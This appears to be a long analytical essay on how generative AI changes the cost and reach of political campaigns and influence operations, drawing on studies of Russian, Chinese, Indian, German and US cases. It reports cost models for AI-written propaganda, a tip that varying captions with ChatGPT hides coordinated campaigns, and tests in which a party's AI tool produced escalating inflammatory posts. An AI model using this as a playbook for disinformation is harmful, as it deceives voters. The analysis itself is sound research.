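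Cheap production also makes it easy to try several versions of a message. The marketing analyst Debra Aho Williamson told NPR that she expects advertisers to test several concepts on small groups and drop those that fail. Large campaigns can make better use of this because testing requires paying for views. Suppose 1 per cent of viewers click on one version and 1.2 per cent click on another. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a campaign needs about 43,500 views of each version to tell them apart reliably, which costs $870 per version at two cents a view. Testing ten versions would use 44 per cent of a $20,000 budget but less than 0.5 per cent of a $2 million budget.

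### Text and the savings from volume

Text was already cheaper than video. But a campaign that makes one video spreads the cost over everyone who sees it, while a campaign that posts thousands of different comments pays to write each one. If AI makes each comment cheaper, the savings grow with the number of comments.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated these savings for organisations that secretly post propaganda at scale. Musser's figures for human labour came from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations, which paid $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and expected 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a post cost 44 cents. A language model could write one for between 0.06 and 2.4 cents, but somebody had to read the drafts and throw out the bad ones. Using a model with a human reviewer is cheaper than having people write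 everything when

(w/(αL) + i)/u < w/L

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster a person can prompt and review than write, i is the computing cost per draft, and u is the share of drafts that are usable. Because i is tiny, this is roughly the same as α × u > 1. If reviewing is four times as fast as writing, the model pays off once more than a quarter of its drafts are usable.

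Musser didn't know α and tried values between 2 and 10. On average, using a model broke even when 25 per cent of its drafts were usable. When 75 per cent were usable, the cost of a post fell by more than two-thirds, and an operation that published 10 million posts saved about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. These are 2023 estimates, and for short posts, current models almost certainly produce usable drafts more than 25 per cent of the time.

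Generative AI would give a fringe group useful savings, but they would be no larger in proportion than those of a government operation that publishes millions of posts, and much smaller in dollars. If a reviewer works six times as fast as a writer, computing costs one cent per draft, and three out of four drafts are usable, the 44-cent post would cost about 11 cents. A group that publishes 500 posts a month would then save about $165 if it paid its writers. If volunteers wrote 15 posts an hour, it would save about 26 hours of their time.

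Musser counted only the cost of writing and noted that maintaining a large network of fake accounts is often more expensive. Even the labour figures are uncertain. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 items a week at the height of its 2016 campaign. That is two to three items per person, far below the hourly rates Musser used. Either the two counts cover different things or most of the staff did other work.

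Evidence from real operations is rarer. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet as part of a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, the site mostly copied articles from other outlets, especially the right-wing Gateway Pundit and Russian state media, and replaced the name of the original source. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because some articles still contained notes from the model, including one stating that the model had written the text.

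Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as in its more active period before it. They left out the two months just before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the effect. The site's articles also covered a wider range of topics after the switch. AI chose some of the material too, since some articles contained the scores a model had given to candidate stories.

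To test quality, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. With only twenty articles on one topic, the study can't rule out a small loss of quality.

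The study is limited as evidence about costs because Wack and colleagues don't know what the operation spent and can't rule out other changes inside it at the same time, such as a bigger budget. Copying articles was already almost free, but AI gave the site original wording and a consistent slant, which copying couldn't provide. A tiny group could now run a similar professional-looking site, though it might not attract visitors.

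AI added variety to spam in India as well. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in India and Taiwan around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants. An Indian influencer explained that varying the captions with ChatGPT made a coordinated campaign harder to spot. Operators there still paid people to post because their labour was cheap, so AI saves less money where wages are low.

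States and commercial operators benefit from the same savings. C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-detection firm Alethea, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that generative AI had cut the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence operations. A fringe movement could hire one of these firms, but so could a government or a large party with far more money.

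### Translation as a fixed cost

A translation is another production cost that doesn't depend on the size of the audience. If a message costs F to make and T to translate into each of k further languages, the cost per view is

(F + k × T)/N + d

A national party in a country with one main language often needs no translation (k = 0), but an exile or diaspora group usually does. It may need to reach supporters at home, their children abroad who read only German or Swedish, and journalists who read English. Suppose such a group has 20,000 viewers and dubs a speech into four more languages at $500 each. Translation then costs 10 cents per view, five times the two cents the group pays for distribution. If AI cuts the price to $5 per language, translation costs a tenth of a cent per view. A party with 5 million viewers would save only about 0.04 of a cent per view on the same four languages.

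Cheap translation also makes more languages worth using. If a group values each viewer at 5 cents, a $500 translation is worth making only if it reaches at least 10,000 viewers, while a $5 translation needs only 100. This helps small groups with scattered supporters, such as the Islamic State, whose supporters have used AI to translate propaganda. But it also lets large parties address minorities whose languages they previously ignored, so a small ethnic party that had been the only one publishing in its community's language could lose that advantage.

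AI also helps political teams understand people whose languages they don't speak. The Indian political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav, a Hindi-speaking northerner, told Daepp and colleagues that staff he had hired in other regions used ChatGPT on their phones to translate local languages into English for him. The English was broken but good enough, and he felt he could now work anywhere in India. A small consultancy or movement could expand this way without hiring interpreters, though it would still need local people.

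AI translation also helps foreign propagandists. DC Weekly's operators used AI to translate Russian state media into English. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a smear campaign linked to China that posted hundreds of apparently AI-written comments in English and Urdu. In Taiwan, fact-checkers used to recognise mainland Chinese operations by their mistakes in converting simplified characters to the traditional ones used there, but AI makes these mistakes rarer. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, told Daepp and colleagues that he had become suspicious of accounts that argued fluently on a Taiwanese forum and in English on American sites at the same time, since few real Taiwanese users could have translated so quickly and so well.

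Turning one format into another has also become cheaper. An Indian consultant showed Daepp and colleagues how to turn a message that would once have been a text or a still picture into a video. Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms, which publish in bulk to build an audience, move from text into video. This matters to small groups because people now spend so much of their social media time on short videos, and a group that could only afford leaflets had nothing to post there.

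### Modi's translated speeches and Khan's cloned voice

The best-known political uses of AI translation and voice cloning are by a head of government and an imprisoned former one. On 17 December 2023, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave a speech in Hindi in Varanasi while visitors from Tamil Nadu listened through earphones to a live Tamil translation. Bhashini, an AI language platform created by Modi's government, provided the translation. During the 2024 election campaign, his party, the BJP, also published AI-dubbed versions of his speeches in several Indian languages.

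India has 22 officially recognised languages, so translation is a large expense for any national party. The BJP could have paid human translators and voice actors, and AI mainly let it work faster and keep Modi's own voice. A small regional party that speaks to one state in one language had little to gain from dubbing, and now faced a prime minister who could address its voters in their own language. Modi also had help that his party didn't need to organise. Daepp and colleagues describe Indian influencers who used AI to portray him with religious imagery or put him into a video of a dancing rapper. When supporters can make professional-looking material at home, a leader with millions of supporters gets more of it than one with a few hundred.

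On the same day as Modi's speech in Varanasi, the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, held an online rally. Khan had been in prison since August, so the party used AI to deliver a message of about four minutes in a clone of his voice. The party said the text was based on notes he had passed on through his lawyers. Internet monitors reported disruption to social media in Pakistan during the rally. After the election of February 2024, the party released a victory speech in the same cloned voice. Its candidates had to run as independents because it had lost the right to a common election symbol. They won more seats than any single party but did not form the government.

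Khan's party was excluded, but it was neither small nor fringe. Millions of Pakistanis already knew his voice and wanted to hear it, so cloning it had a value that cloning an unknown activist's voice would not. The party could also have had an actor read the notes, as parties with imprisoned leaders have long done, so AI probably added emotional force more than information. Nobody can tell how many votes the clone added, because Khan's imprisonment was itself a powerful reason to support his candidates. In the cost model, AI solved a production problem that money couldn't, while internet disruption made distribution harder.

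### Where the quality fails

AI works less well in languages with little digital text to train on. Daepp and colleagues found that this still limited its use in many Indian languages. The smallest linguistic minorities, which human translators serve worst, may therefore also get the worst machine translations. In Musser's terms, fewer drafts are usable and each takes longer to review.

Checking translations costs some groups less than others. A diaspora group or an ethnic minority party usually has members who speak the language and will correct a translation for free. A large party from outside the community has to find and pay someone to do it, or risk publishing nonsense. Broken English was good enough for Shrivastav to understand his staff, but a leaflet of that quality in a voter's own language could do more harm than no leaflet.

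Text in well-resourced languages can also need heavy editing. LaChapelle and Tucker (2023), in *Generative AI in Political Advertising*, argued that cheap tools would help campaigns that lack large digital teams, and then asked ChatGPT for a social media advertisement for an invented candidate. The ad was full of stock phrases. It also promised local jobs and cheaper prescription drugs and took a fairly liberal position, none of which was in the prompt. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but checking their output still takes staff time. LaChapelle and Tucker point out that false statements slip through most easily in campaigns that don't have the staff to read everything they generate.

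If models default to familiar mainstream positions, a radical group would also have to edit their output more than a moderate one. Someone who wants a generic appeal for better schools can often use the first draft, but someone arguing for an unusual doctrine in the vocabulary of a small movement has to explain it to the model and correct the result, or write without AI.

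## Which parties and candidates use generative AI, and what it gains them

If generative AI is worth most to groups that can't pay designers, small parties should use it more than large ones. The most complete test so far is Kruschinski and Votta's study of Germany's federal election of February 2025. They collected 68,994 unpaid Facebook and Instagram posts that 37 parties published in the last four weeks of the campaign, from more than 5,000 accounts, including those of national parties, local branches, candidates and youth wings. They looked only for AI-made images and videos, so a party that wrote every caption with ChatGPT but illustrated its posts with photographs would count as a non-user.

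### How the researchers found the AI images

Kruschinski and Votta ran every image and video still through Sightengine, a commercial classifier that uses texture, colour and composition to score how likely it is, from 0 to 1, that AI made a picture. Trained coders then reviewed anything that scored 0.1 or more. They could also read the caption and comments, look for a platform's AI label and run an image search. The coders confirmed AI use in 945 posts, or 1.4 per cent of the total.

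Because the cut-off of 0.1 is low, the coders had to look at many genuine photographs, but Sightengine missed fewer AI images. In a test with 2,115 images, 563 of them made with AI, it missed about 30 per cent of the AI images at a cut-off of 0.5 and about 18 per cent at 0.1. The coders could throw out false alarms, but they never saw the AI images that Sightengine had missed, so the counts are lower bounds.

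The true number may be much higher. Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025), in *A new face of political advertising?*, studied the Instagram posts of the major German parties and their youth organisations in the last six weeks of the same campaign. They had people look for AI images first and used Sightengine only as a check. The images these people judged to be AI-made had a median Sightengine score of 0.02, so at least half of them would never have reached Kruschinski and Votta's coders. Either the human judges mistook many real pictures for AI images, or the classifier works badly on campaign graphics. Geise and colleagues suspect that slogans and logos confuse it, but think this explains only part of the discrepancy.

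The classifier and human coders probably both miss more of the AI use in parties with professional staff, which would exaggerate the lead of small parties. A volunteer is more likely to post whatever the generator produced, while a designer at a large party is more likely to combine an AI image with real photographs and lettering, which makes it harder for the classifier to detect. People have a similar problem, because they recognise AI images largely by their mistakes. Geise and colleagues' coders noted faulty textures or surfaces in 59 per cent of the AI images they found, and visible errors such as extra fingers in 37 per cent.

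### Three parties made most of the difference

Overall, minor parties used AI visuals most often, in 9.2 per cent of their posts, compared with 7.0 per cent of the AfD's and 0.4 per cent of the other major parties'. The pattern changes when the figure for minor parties is broken down.

| Party or group | Posts with AI visuals | All posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partei des Fortschritts (PdF) | 88 | 158 | 55.7% |
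| Die Heimat | 39 | 75 | 52.0% |
| Bayernpartei | 37 | 131 | 28.2% |
| The other 26 minor parties | 17 | 1,612 | 1.1% |
| AfD | 497 | 7,146 | 7.0% |
| The other 7 major parties | 267 | 59,872 | 0.4% |

The PdF, Die Heimat and the Bayernpartei published 164 of the 181 AI posts by minor parties. The PdF, or Party of Progress, is a moderate party that won one seat in the European Parliament in 2024. Die Heimat is neo-Nazi, and the Bayernpartei wants an independent Bavaria. The other 26 minor parties used AI visuals in 1.1 per cent of their posts, the same rate as the major parties combined, and the researchers detected no AI posts from 22 of them.

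A fair comparison leaves out the heaviest users on both sides, however, and without the AfD the major parties' rate also falls, to 0.4 per cent. Dropping one of the eight major parties is roughly equivalent to dropping four of the 29 minor ones. The fourth-largest source among the minor parties was dieBasis, which grew out of protests against Covid-19 restrictions and made ten of the remaining 17 AI posts. Without the four largest sources, the minor parties' rate is 7 posts in 1,320, or 0.5 per cent. So the typical minor party used AI images about as rarely as the typical major one.

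Some of the parties with no AI posts published so little that a low rate of use would probably not have shown up. A party that uses AI in 1 per cent of its posts, for example, will usually have no AI post among 17. Low output can also inflate the rate. The Bergpartei, a tiny Berlin party, reached 33 per cent with one AI image in three posts. But one of the parties without any AI visuals published 566 posts, so low output can't explain every case.

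There is even less evidence about fringe movements. Practically all the study's evidence of heavy AI use by a small radical party comes from 39 posts by the neo-Nazi party Die Heimat. Kruschinski and Votta found no AI visuals from the three revolutionary left parties they studied, the Marxist-Leninist MLPD, the communist DKP and the Trotskyist SGP.

Small parties may differ so much in their use of AI because one person can determine what a small party publishes. The PdF's 88 AI posts are about three a day, which a single enthusiastic volunteer could make. If that volunteer had preferred to use a camera, the party might have posted no AI content. In a party with thousands of accounts, enthusiasts and sceptics average out, so extreme rates are much less likely. We should expect some tiny parties to use AI heavily and many not at all, even if small parties have no greater need for it.

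The AfD published 53 per cent of all the AI posts in the study, almost three times as many as the 29 minor parties together. *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), a summary on the website of ZeMKI, a media research centre at the University of Bremen, mistakes the 69,000 posts for AI-generated ones and attributes 7 per cent of them to the AfD. The 7 per cent is the share of the AfD's own posts that contained AI visuals.

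### What the images showed

Parties also differed in what they used AI for. The table shows the percentage of each group's AI posts with each feature. A post can be both positive and negative, for example if it praises the party and attacks a rival.

| Feature of the AI posts | AfD | Other major parties | Minor parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried an AI label | 4 | 37 | 4 |
| Looked like a real photograph or film | 81 | 53 | 66 |
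| Was a video | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| Negative tone | 69 | 39 | 56 |
| Positive tone | 61 | 82 | 84 |
| Showed ordinary citizens | 63 | 52 | 49 |
| Showed people as criminals | 7 | under 1 | 2 |

The largest difference is in labelling. Several established parties had signed an agreement to label AI content, and Kruschinski and Votta think it restrained them. However, their count includes labels that the platforms added, so the parties may not have chosen to label all of the 37 per cent. Geise and colleagues found no labels on any of their 68 AI images, 29 of which came from parties other than the AfD or from youth organisations. If the established parties had labelled a third of those 29, the study should have found about ten labels. The two studies looked at different accounts, which may explain some of this, but the established parties probably have a worse record on labelling than the table suggests.

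Only about six of the minor parties' 181 AI posts were videos. In early 2025 a convincing AI video took more money and patience than an AI image, so the better-equipped parties made more videos. Prices have since fallen a great deal, and the gap may have narrowed.

The AfD stands out for using realistic AI images in its attacks. It had already used such images before the 2024 state election in Brandenburg, where it was leading the polls. On Connecticut Public (2024), Alisa Schellenberg, a political editor at *Die Zeit*, compared the look of the party's AI-made advertisements to Nazi propaganda. The advertisements contrasted blond, athletic Germans with Middle Eastern-looking people in the shadows. A photographer could have staged such pictures with models, but that would have taken longer, and someone might have refused to take part. AI therefore saves a radical party money and also lets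 it produce a realistic picture of a threat that nobody has photographed.

AI-generated citizens offer a similar advantage. Geise and colleagues classified 38 per cent of the AI images they found as testimonials, in which one or more "ordinary" people appear to represent the party. They find this paradoxical, since a testimonial is supposed to show that real people support the party. But AI-generated people would clearly be useful to a neo-Nazi party whose supporters fear for their jobs if their faces appear on its posters. Nobody has tested whether this is why Die Heimat used so many AI images.

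### Likes, comments and shares

Kruschinski and Votta then asked whether AI posts drew more engagement. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected engagement) = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × minor + b₃ × (AI × minor) + controls + party

The variable AI is 1 for a post with AI visuals and 0 otherwise, and minor is 1 for a post by a minor party. The model controls for the platform, the number of days to the election and the party's ideology, and the party term allows each party its own normal level of engagement. Because the model uses logarithms, AI multiplies engagement by exp(b₁) for a major party and by exp(b₁) × exp(b₃) for a minor one. If AI had helped minor parties more than major ones, exp(b₃) would be above 1.

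AI posts drew 1.34 times as much engagement (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 1.56). This ratio was an estimated 1.01 times as large for minor parties as for major ones (interval 0.62 to 1.65). Kruschinski and Votta conclude that the advantage "accrues equally to major and minor parties", and treat this as support for normalization.

The interval is too wide for that conclusion. If the true extra multiplier were 0.62, AI would multiply a minor party's engagement by 1.34 × 0.62, or 0.83, so its AI posts would get 17 per cent less engagement than its other posts. If it were 1.65, AI would multiply engagement by 2.21. The data are compatible with both results and everything in between. The study found no sign that small parties gained more from AI images, but it couldn't have detected a moderately large difference in either direction.

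The interval is wide mainly because minor parties published only 181 AI posts. All but 17 of these came from the PdF, Die Heimat and the Bayernpartei, so b₃ mostly describes how those three parties' followers reacted. The AfD published 65 per cent of the major parties' AI posts, so the 34 per cent figure depends heavily on AfD supporters and may not apply to a party of pensioners or Greens.

AI may not be the cause of the higher engagement. The study is observational, and Kruschinski and Votta point out that they didn't control for a post's topic, how much the party spent or how good the post was otherwise. About a third of the AI posts dealt with immigration, which may provoke reactions whatever the picture. The model also adjusts for differences in normal engagement between parties, but not between accounts. If a party's head office uses AI more than its village branches do, AI posts will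 look successful simply because the head office has more followers.

But if the 34 per cent is a real effect and is the same for everyone, minor parties would still gain more in proportion, because as a group they used AI more often. AI visuals in 9.2 per cent of their posts would raise their total engagement by about 3 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for the major parties. For the PdF the gain would be about 19 per cent. The test for an extra multiplier can't detect this kind of equalization, because it comes from how often parties use AI and not from how well each AI post does.

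But the equalizing effect is small. The average major party published about 8,400 posts in four weeks and the average minor party 68, so a few per cent more engagement on each side barely changes the gap between them. Ideology mattered much more than AI in the model. Posts by far-right parties drew about seven times as much engagement as posts by centre-left parties, although the interval is wide, from 1.45 to 33.5 times, because there are few far-right parties.

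The study also can't show whether AI let small parties publish more, which is the first effect to expect if it makes content easier to produce. That would require data on the same parties before they had the software. No minor party, including the three heaviest users of AI, won as much as 1.5 per cent of the vote. The AfD doubled its share between 2021 and 2025, from 10.4 to 20.8 per cent. But the Left also nearly doubled its share, from 4.9 to 8.8 per cent, though fewer than 1 per cent of its posts contained AI visuals.

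### The AfD's head office and its software

Geise and colleagues looked at 1,553 images from the parties' official channels and 315 from their youth organisations, and judged 68 to be AI-made. The AfD published 39 of these. AI images made up about half of everything it posted on its federal account, and the share stayed stable throughout the campaign. Kruschinski and Votta found a share of only 7 per cent across all of the AfD's accounts, including local ones. The two studies used different methods and covered slightly different periods, but the gap is so large that the federal party almost certainly used AI images far more than the local branches did.

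The AfD's local branches used AI images much less than its head office, though still far more than other major parties did. We would expect the opposite if AI were mainly a substitute for money, because the local branches have the least money and the head office could most easily hire a photographer. The AfD also reported a campaign budget of at least €6 million, as did every other major party in the study.

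The AfD has kept using AI as it has grown. AI generated many of the images in its campaign for the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, according to Die Zeit's *AfD-Wahlkampagne* (2026). In July 2026 journalists revealed that the party had also built its own AI software, Alternita. A company belonging to the party's federal executive developed it, according to *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD*, a summary of an investigation by the German news organisation CORRECTIV. The party planned to present the tool at its conference in Erfurt, and the channels of its co-leader, Alice Weidel, were already connected to it.

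Alternita turns a user's message into posts, slogans and graphics in the AfD's design. It runs on commercial American models, which The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026) identifies as Google's Gemini, OpenAI's models and Anthropic's Claude. CORRECTIV reporters posed as party members to test it, and Ellerton (2026), in *Investigation*, reports that it wrote a post about a "rainbow dictatorship" with an AI image of a burning rainbow flag. When the reporters uploaded articles about migration, it produced increasingly aggressive wording on request, including a call for "remigration", the far right's word for mass deportation. It also turned material from a neo-Nazi publication into new posts without blocking it or displaying a warning.

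The tests show what the software can do, but not how many members use it or whether their posts reach anyone new. A group of forty people could do much of what Alternita does by giving an ordinary chatbot their programme, their logo and a few sample posts. A party with tens of thousands of members gains more from such a tool, however, because it can build the tool once and every local branch can then publish in the same style. According to Ellerton, the marketing material advertises a unified political line online as well as speed. Tiny groups don't gain from that unity because they don't have the same coordination problem.

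Alternita therefore fits the normalization hypothesis. It also complicates Kruschinski and Votta's expectation that centralised parties will be slow to adopt AI, because the AfD's central office is promoting it.

### American challengers and incumbents

In the largest study of candidates, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) identified 12,977 people in the United States who ran for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general or mayor between 2023 and 2025. They collected text and images from the candidates' campaign websites and X accounts, along with 2,076 campaign emails. They couldn't find a website or X account for many candidates, and they didn't analyse video.

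One study of US campaigns used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, to check text and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to check images. It combined the results into one score per campaign, from 0 for no sign of AI to 1 for using AI for everything. The detectors flagged 7.6 per cent of the texts and 6.1 per cent of the images. Scores rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures.

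The share of campaign images that the model flagged as AI-made, 6.1 per cent, is a poor guide to how many really were. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked the model on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had classified as AI-made and half as real. The model missed about a third of the images classified as AI-made (16.5 per cent of the whole set) and flagged about a tenth of those classified as real (5.2 per cent of the whole set). With that error rate, it would flag about 10 per cent of a collection containing no AI images, which is more than it flagged in the campaigns. Either it made fewer mistakes with campaign photographs or the earlier classification was partly wrong.

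Comparisons between groups of candidates can still be useful if the detector makes similar mistakes for each group. Incumbents scored 20 per cent lower than challengers (interval 15 to 25 per cent) after controlling for party, type of race, funding and state law. Candidates for open seats, where no incumbent was running, scored 7 per cent lower than challengers. But the difference between incumbents and challengers is only 0.014 on the scale from 0 to 1, because all groups had low scores.

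Candidates with more money used very slightly more AI content. A candidate at the 75th percentile of funding, with $237,907, scored 3.8 per cent higher for AI content than one at the 25th percentile, with $19,581. This relationship was about the same for incumbents and challengers. Candidates for Congress, whose campaigns are usually more expensive, also scored 16 per cent higher than candidates for state legislatures. If campaigns used AI mainly because they were short of money, the poorest ones should have used it most.

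Something else must explain why challengers use more AI, and it may be that they had to create their campaign material from scratch. An incumbent first elected in 2018 may still have a website from that year and an archive of photographs from events in office. A challenger who set up a campaign in 2024 had to write a biography and a list of policies when ChatGPT was already available. Gueorguieva and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the difference will shrink as incumbents replace their old material.

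None of this is evidence about fringe candidates. Gueorguieva and colleagues included only general-election candidates, and only the two with the most votes where more than two ran. The data therefore leave out Libertarians and independent extremists who finished third or lower, as well as radical outsiders who lost a primary. Most of the challengers must be Republicans and Democrats, who were often at a disadvantage but had a major party's name on the ballot.

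Spending reports also suggest what campaigns use AI for. In the data for federal races and for state races in Massachusetts, Washington, Colorado and California, 129 of the candidates reported paying for AI tools. They most often bought Prompt.io, which handles voter outreach, and Calltime AI, which helps with fundraising calls, followed by the writing aid Grammarly, the transcription service Otter AI and OpenAI's products. Only four paid for tools that make images or other media, and the detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129. Campaigns may therefore get much of the benefit of AI from office work, which counts of posts and images don't capture. The reports also leave out free tools, which poor campaigns are more likely to rely on.

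Candidates almost never told voters about their use of AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found a disclosure statement on one website and in none of the 505 X posts whose images a model had flagged as AI-generated, although some of those images were probably real photographs.

By 2025, twenty-six states had passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require labels on it. Candidates subject to a prohibition scored 15 per cent higher on AI use than candidates in states without a law, but this could be because states where campaigns used AI heavily were quicker to legislate. Gueorguieva and colleagues therefore also compared each state's candidates after its law took effect with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year.

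In this comparison, the laws made no detectable difference overall. Federal candidates produced somewhat less AI content where a law applied (an estimate of −0.035 on a transformed scale, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005). The estimate for state candidates was −0.026, but its interval included zero. The municipal sample had only 144 candidates. I wouldn't read much into one clear result out of four, and Gueorguieva and colleagues warn that the differences don't show that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Most of these laws cover only deceptive material, often only in the last one to four months before an election. A candidate who uses AI to illustrate a promise about schools isn't breaking them, so there is no reason to expect that kind of use to fall.

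### Size, ideology or attitude to norms

Party size explains less of the difference in AI use than the headline figures suggest. DGAP, a German foreign-policy think tank, reports that smaller parties used AI to overcome a lack of resources in the European and state elections of 2024, and the PdF and the Bayernpartei may well have done the same in 2025. But most minor parties made no AI images that year, the AfD's head office made plenty, and American campaigns with more money used slightly more AI. Lack of money may be a reason to start using AI, but it doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

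Radical ideology in general doesn't explain AI use either, given the lack of AI posts from the revolutionary left. The Left party, the most left-wing of the established parties, used AI visuals in 0.8 per cent of its posts. Far-right ideology is a more plausible explanation, because the AfD and Die Heimat were both heavy users. But they are only two parties, and the moderate PdF used AI most. In the United States, Republicans scored just 5 per cent higher than Democrats.

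Stephanie Geise, the lead researcher of the Instagram study, favours an explanation based on norms. She told ZeMKI that far-right parties have "fewer qualms" about using every possible means of communication, including ethically questionable ones. Kruschinski and Votta similarly argue that the AfD's heavy use reflects a strategic choice and not just a shortage of resources. Norms and strategy would explain the AfD's unlabelled, realistic images better than its size does. They would also explain why rich parties mostly didn't use AI, though they had every opportunity to.

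Nobody has measured the parties' attitudes separately from their behaviour, so we can't infer that a party has few qualms from its use of unlabelled AI images and then use that lack of qualms to explain the images. Some of the evidence also doesn't fit the explanation. The Jusos, the youth organisation of the Social Democrats, published 13 of the 15 AI images that Geise and colleagues found on the youth channels. Young activists in an established party may like new tools more than their elders do. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), a left-wing nationalist party founded in 2024, had few old habits to break, but Kruschinski and Votta found only one AI visual in its 692 posts.

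Researchers could help separate these explanations by asking the people who run party accounts about their budgets, their skills and what they consider acceptable, or by following the same parties through several elections. If norms are the main cause, established parties should use AI images more once such images seem normal, and the AfD's lead should shrink even if its finances don't change. If money is the main cause, a small party that wins seats, and with them public funding and staff, should start replacing its AI images with photographs, which the AfD hasn't done.

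## Getting the material seen

People see a political post because they follow the account, a platform's ranking software puts it in their feed, the sender paid to show it to them, or journalists report on it. Small groups are usually short of followers, money and press attention, and AI helps with some of these much more than with others.

### Paid advertising

AI does little to help a small group buy views. In the earlier cost-per-view model, cheap production frees part of a small budget, but the platform or television station still charges for every view.

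In the 2026 US midterm elections, the money spent on AI advertisements came overwhelmingly from the two major parties and their allies. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, according to the journalism institute Poynter, cited in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party, which held the White House, made about 90 per cent of the ads. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but that growth mostly reflects a very low starting point, which the ratio implies was about $60,000.

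By September 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 164 AI ads, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Pro-Republican sponsors accounted for 83 per cent of the spending and pro-Democratic sponsors for 14 per cent. Independent candidates, issue groups and everyone else accounted for the remaining 3 per cent, or about $2.4 million.

The project finds AI ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it probably misses ads by obscure groups most often. Disclaimers can't help much, since *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 per cent of the AI campaign videos found by October had none. But even if the project found every ad by groups that can't afford much airtime, the totals wouldn't change much.

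AI ads were also a small part of the advertising the big parties bought. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) counted $463 million of advertising in US Senate races alone in the two weeks from 28 September to 11 October, about two and a half times the $187 million spent on AI ads.

An outsider with money can buy views too. Sanseito, a Japanese far-right party, won 14 seats in the upper house election of July 2025, up from one three years earlier, according to the Cyprus Mail (2025). It paid Google 37 million yen for advertising in 2024, 14 times as much as the year before, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Political Parties Boosting Online Outreach Spending* (2025). In 2025 it paid about 105 million yen, or roughly $700,000. The table gives 2025 figures from the parties' official funding reports, as cited in *Japan Opposition Sanseito Spends Big on Google Ads in 2025* (2026). The parties itemise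 their costs differently, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Party | Million yen | What the money paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Sanseito | 105 | Google advertising |
| Komeito | 89 | YouTube advertising |
| Reiwa Shinsengumi | 67 | Internet advertising |
| Team Mirai | 3.6 | Google advertising |
| Democratic Party for the People | 70 | Making videos for web ads |
| Constitutional Democratic Party | 65 | Making videos for online use |
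| Japan Innovation Party | 49 | Mostly making and editing short videos |

AI could cut the bills in the last three rows, but not Sanseito's. The figures don't show that the ads won Sanseito its seats, because a party gaining support finds it easier to raise money for advertising.

### Europe without Meta and Google ads

Parties in the European Union can no longer officially buy views on the largest platforms, though politicians can still post for free. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped delivering political, electoral and social-issue ads there on 6 October 2025, and Google also stopped running political ads in the EU. An EU regulation that limits the targeting of political ads was about to take effect, and Meta called its requirements unworkable in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025).

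In Germany, the parties that spent the most on ads were in the centre. Who Targets Me estimates in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* that political ad spending totalled around €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The AfD spent 2.75 per cent of that, or roughly €385,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the CDU and the SPD each spent about five times as much.

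Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, argues that the withdrawal therefore helped the AfD and probably influenced, but didn't decide, the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt. The group infers this from which parties used to spend the most on ads. The AfD had already doubled its national vote between 2021 and 2025, while ads were still on sale.

Estonia had the opposite pattern. Daily Baltic's *Parties turn to organic posts under social media ad ban* (2026) reports that in the last month before the 2023 parliamentary election, the national-conservative party Isamaa spent €35,000 on Meta ads, and the Reform Party and the Social Democrats €20,000 more. The Conservative People's Party, on the radical right, spent about €75,000, the most of the four. Withdrawing ads hurts the parties that were buying them, and those parties aren't always centrist.

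Meta and Google's ban on political ads in the EU may have hurt small parties more than large ones, although small parties spent less on ads. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, found in *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025) that centre-left and centre-right parties together accounted for at least half of political ad spending on Meta in eight of ten EU countries. It also found that pensioners' parties, animal rights parties and regional movements used targeted ads to reach their voters. Without ads, a large party still has television coverage and a famous leader, but a pensioners' party may have no other way to reach pensioners who have never heard of it.

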